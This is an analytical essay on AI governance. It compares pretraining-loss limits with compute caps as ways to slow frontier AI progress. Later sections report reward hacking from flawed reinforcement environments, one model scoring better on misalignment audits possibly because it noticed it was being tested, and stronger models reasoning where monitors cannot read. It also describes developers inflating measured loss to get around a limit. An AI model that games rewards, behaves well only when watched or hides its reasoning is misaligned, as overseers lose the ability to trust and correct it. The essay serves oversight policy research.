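GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible. Epoch AI has measured progress at the frontier at 16.6 points a year, so the gap is equal to about 16 months of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss shows roughly the least a model can do, but not the most. A limit meant to keep AI below a given level has to reflect the most a model can do.

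Broader evidence also suggests that AI capabilities can improve faster without a large drop in pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in that period.

These examples count against compute too. GPT-4.5 was a larger model than GPT-4o, on which o3 was probably built. Unless OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning for o3 than outsiders think, a compute cap, like a loss limit, would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Loss did no better than compute at separating DeepSeek-V3 from Llama 3.1 405B. Llama had the slightly lower loss on varied text, so a limit between the two would have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which was stronger in mathematics and programming. But the losses differed by only about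 1%, while the compute totals differed more than elevenfold, so loss at least showed that the two base models were close.

Loss looks like a better measure of capability among one developer's recent models. 机器之心 gives the loss and score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. But newer models also tended to score higher, so better reinforcement learning over the same months may explain some of the agreement.

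### Why the trends diverged in 2026

OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, while the ECI and MCI did not. METR's hypothesis, from a note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich that Techkoll summarises, is that models differ in how well they use additional output, which would allow scores to rise while loss stays almost the same.

On this account, OpenAI's models improved from 2024 to late 2025 mostly by learning to reason at length, while their base models improved little. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, but overall scores could have kept rising at their old pace if the gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time. Both indices let models use as much output as they need, so their scores combine the two effects.

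OpenAI has reported that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which fits the hypothesis. A benchmark that allowed no written reasoning would be a more direct test. If the hypothesis is right, scores on it should have accelerated in 2026 along with the fall in loss.

If the researchers are right, two models with the same ECI score could pose different risks. The one with the lower loss might be able to solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which would leave a monitor less to read and make the model harder to supervise. This is a good reason to track loss even though it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning.

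Anthropic's figures show a weaker version of the same change. Its loss fell by about 0.02 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then to November if the unreleased models are included. METR agrees that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggests the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

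### How much progress would a loss limit stop?

The best direct estimate is that capability would keep growing at about half its usual pace under a limit on pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, then fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date.

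At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress that didn't depend on lower loss made up 52% of the total (interval 35% to 75%).

A fixed compute cap can be judged in much the same way. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the share of progress that remains when training compute stops growing is

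ln(g) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

where g is the annual gain in efficiency and h is the annual growth in training compute without a cap. With h at 4.1, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the share is 44% if efficiency triples each year and 62% if it grows tenfold. On these rough figures, neither limit clearly slows progress more than the other. They leave different kinds of progress untouched, since a loss limit allows more reinforcement learning and a compute cap allows better methods of every kind.

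Both estimates could be too low. Developers under a loss limit would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning than the models Ivanov studied received. If Kaplan is right that efficiency now dominates progress, the share left by a compute cap is probably well above 62%. The loss-limit estimate could also be too high for the frontier, because open models may have improved at a fixed loss by training on the outputs of stronger closed ones. Ivanov is unsure how well the result applies to closed models.

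### Comparing loss across companies

Raw loss figures from different companies can mislead because each company splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token and would make Anthropic appear much closer to a shared limit than it was.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for differences in how models split text into tokens by using the total loss over a text, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the average loss per token. Suppose model A splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.90, while model B splits it into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.70. B has the lower average loss, but its total of 910 is slightly worse than A's 900. Dividing both totals by A's 1,000 tokens gives losses of 0.90 for A and 0.91 for B, which can be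 compared directly.

To compare models' losses, the models also need to predict the same text. OpenAI tested only on its own code, which may favour recent models, but Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of text matters less than one might expect. Losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the main estimate hardly changed with the text used. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared test set. To test closed models, that body would also need access to the base models, which companies rarely let outsiders use.

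Even after these corrections, loss isn't the same as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have lower perplexity while being less accurate. Suppose two models answer two-option questions. One always gives the right option a probability of 55%, so it is always correct and has a loss of 0.60. The other gives the right option 99% on nine questions out of ten and 1% on the tenth, so it is wrong a tenth of the time but has a loss of only 0.47. Averaging over a lot of varied text should reduce such effects, but they could still affect a limit that depends on differences of a few hundredths.

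### Making a good model look bad

Developers usually want a low loss, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to report a high one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give the correct token a probability of zero.

Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a smaller one. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand, its average loss would be about 0.02 higher than if it predicted those tokens perfectly. That is about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. The developer could choose tokens that hardly matter for useful work, or restore the model's ability to predict them during later training.

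Kaplan describes changes that would be harder to call cheating. Developers normally reduce the size of the parameter updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could adjust this step, train with a different objective, or let the format of the test text differ more from that of the training data. Each change could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. Customers don't choose products by the base model's loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by raising it. To lower its ECI score, by contrast, a company would have to release a worse product or misreport the result.

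Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a base model is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, except by deliberate sabotage. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether hidden abilities return. They admit it may be unclear what counts as manipulation when a company has a legitimate reason to change its training objective. Kaplan's objection is convincing against a limit that relies on self-reported loss, but less so against one with auditors inside the company.

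### Would developers shift to reinforcement learning?

Kaplan's other main objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to train small base models and then use very heavy reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. A compute cap that counts both stages equally doesn't create this incentive.

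Kaplan argues that heavier reinforcement learning could make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. Such mistakes matter more when the developer trains the model more intensively.

Kaplan also compares four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. In automated audits, the larger and stronger the base model, the lower the misalignment score, where lower is better:

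| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. All four models also came from one company and went through a similar process, so they can't show what would happen with much heavier reinforcement learning.

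OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that better base models will do more reasoning where monitors can't see it. Kaplan accepts some of the evidence for this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan expects stronger base models to make better monitors too. There is too little published evidence to show which risk is greater, but both companies' concerns suggest that limiting only one stage of training is a mistake.

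### Other ways of slowing progress

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, favour the loss limit even in its current form but rank it below other ways of slowing AI. They assess a simple version in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least a few months. They argue that a flawed standard could improve over time and that a first agreement would make it easier to add limits on other stages of training.

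They doubt the limit would be enough. Existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build better systems despite the limit. The limit would also let unused pretraining methods accumulate, as a compute cap would. They would favour the limit much more if the agreement also restricted research into those methods.

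The alternatives they discuss include moving compute away from research on AI capabilities and delaying the deployment of new models. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman ranks compute caps first and deployment delays second. Stein-Perlman objects to any plan that limits only the capability of individual models, because research would continue and another country might steal the results.

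Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators based at the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Most of these measures require a finished model, so they suit a pause between models better than a cap on training.

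### Five tests

Effective compute and a developer's research compute are two other possible measures. Research compute means all the operations a developer uses for experiments and training, but not for running models for customers. The table compares the four measures.

| Test | Training compute | Effective compute | Pretraining loss | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers know it before a run? | Yes, from the plan | Roughly | Roughly, from smaller runs | Yes, from the budget |
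| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, from chip, power and cloud records | Only with company data and reference runs | Only with access to the base model | Partly; its use requires inside access |
| Is it comparable across developers? | Yes, with one counting rule | Only with a shared reference method | Yes, on shared text and adjusted for tokens | Yes, with one definition of research |
| Is it hard to manipulate? | Moderately | Not without auditors | Not without auditors | Moderately |
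| Does it follow capability? | Loosely, and less as methods improve | Well for pretraining only, if based on loss | Well for pretraining only | It follows the pace of progress, not the level |

Effective compute sounds like the ideal compromise, since it counts both operations and efficiency. But the usual way to estimate it is to measure a model's loss and ask how much compute an older method would have needed to match it:

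effective compute = C_ref × ((L_ref − E) / (L − E))^(1/0.18)

Here C_ref and L_ref are the compute and loss of a reference model, L is the new model's loss and E is the floor. The result adds little to the loss itself, and it depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows. If the corrected exponent applies to OpenAI's code, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would be a 4.5-fold gain in effective compute with a floor of 0.3, and about a 34-fold gain with a floor of 0.6. A regulator would do better to limit the loss directly.

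Research compute measures how much computation a company can use to find better methods as well as to apply them. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. A limit on total research compute could therefore slow progress even if every run was small. But it couldn't hold AI below a chosen level, since the company would keep advancing, and AI researchers might achieve more with each operation. Companies could also relabel research as customer service or product work.

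Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, along with figures on AI's share of research work and on the oversight of AI agents. Embedded outside evaluators would verify the numbers. The public may still learn little from this inside access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

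Training compute still does best on the tests that matter most for enforcement. A developer can add up the planned operations before training starts, but has to forecast loss from smaller runs. If the forecast is too high by 0.01 and the reducible loss is 0.30, the corrected exponent implies that the developer has planned about 20% more compute than the limit allows. The developer could measure loss during training and stop early, but only if the rules specified how to treat the drop that normally comes at the end of pretraining.

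Compute also leaves physical traces. Inspectors can count chips, check power use and compare a developer's figures with those of its cloud provider, all without handling a secret model. A loss limit does not help inspectors find a hidden training run. This weakness matters more for a treaty between governments that suspect each other of cheating than for a voluntary agreement among a few well-known companies.

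### Using both limits

An agreement could combine the two limits, using compute to find the runs that need inspection and loss to decide which of them must stop. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute as a first filter. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, inspectors would examine every declared run above 10^22 FLOP. They could also measure the model's loss at intervals on text that the developer has never seen.

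Auditors could compare a run's reported loss with its compute to help check both figures. If a run uses a lot of compute but its reported loss is unusually high, it may be badly designed, or its developer may have tampered with the loss measurement. Developers differ so much in efficiency that a mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, but it would give auditors a reason to look for hidden abilities.

Keeping a cap on total compute alongside the loss limit would also limit the compute spent on reinforcement learning, which a loss limit alone would not. Suppose a developer needs three quarters of its compute allowance to reach the loss limit and spends the rest on reinforcement learning. If pretraining becomes three times as efficient, the developer can reach the same loss with a quarter of the allowance and triple its reinforcement learning. Further efficiency gains could at most free the whole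 allowance for reinforcement learning, four times the original amount. By Ord's rough estimate, a fourfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only as much capability as 1.6 times as much pretraining.

Better reinforcement learning methods and better use of long reasoning would still raise capability under both limits. Regulators would need to test finished models for those gains, using a score such as the ECI and specific tests for dangerous abilities and evasion of monitors. If the scores kept rising, regulators could lower the compute cap, which would leave less room for reinforcement learning. They would still have to choose the first loss limit without knowing which abilities would appear just beyond it.
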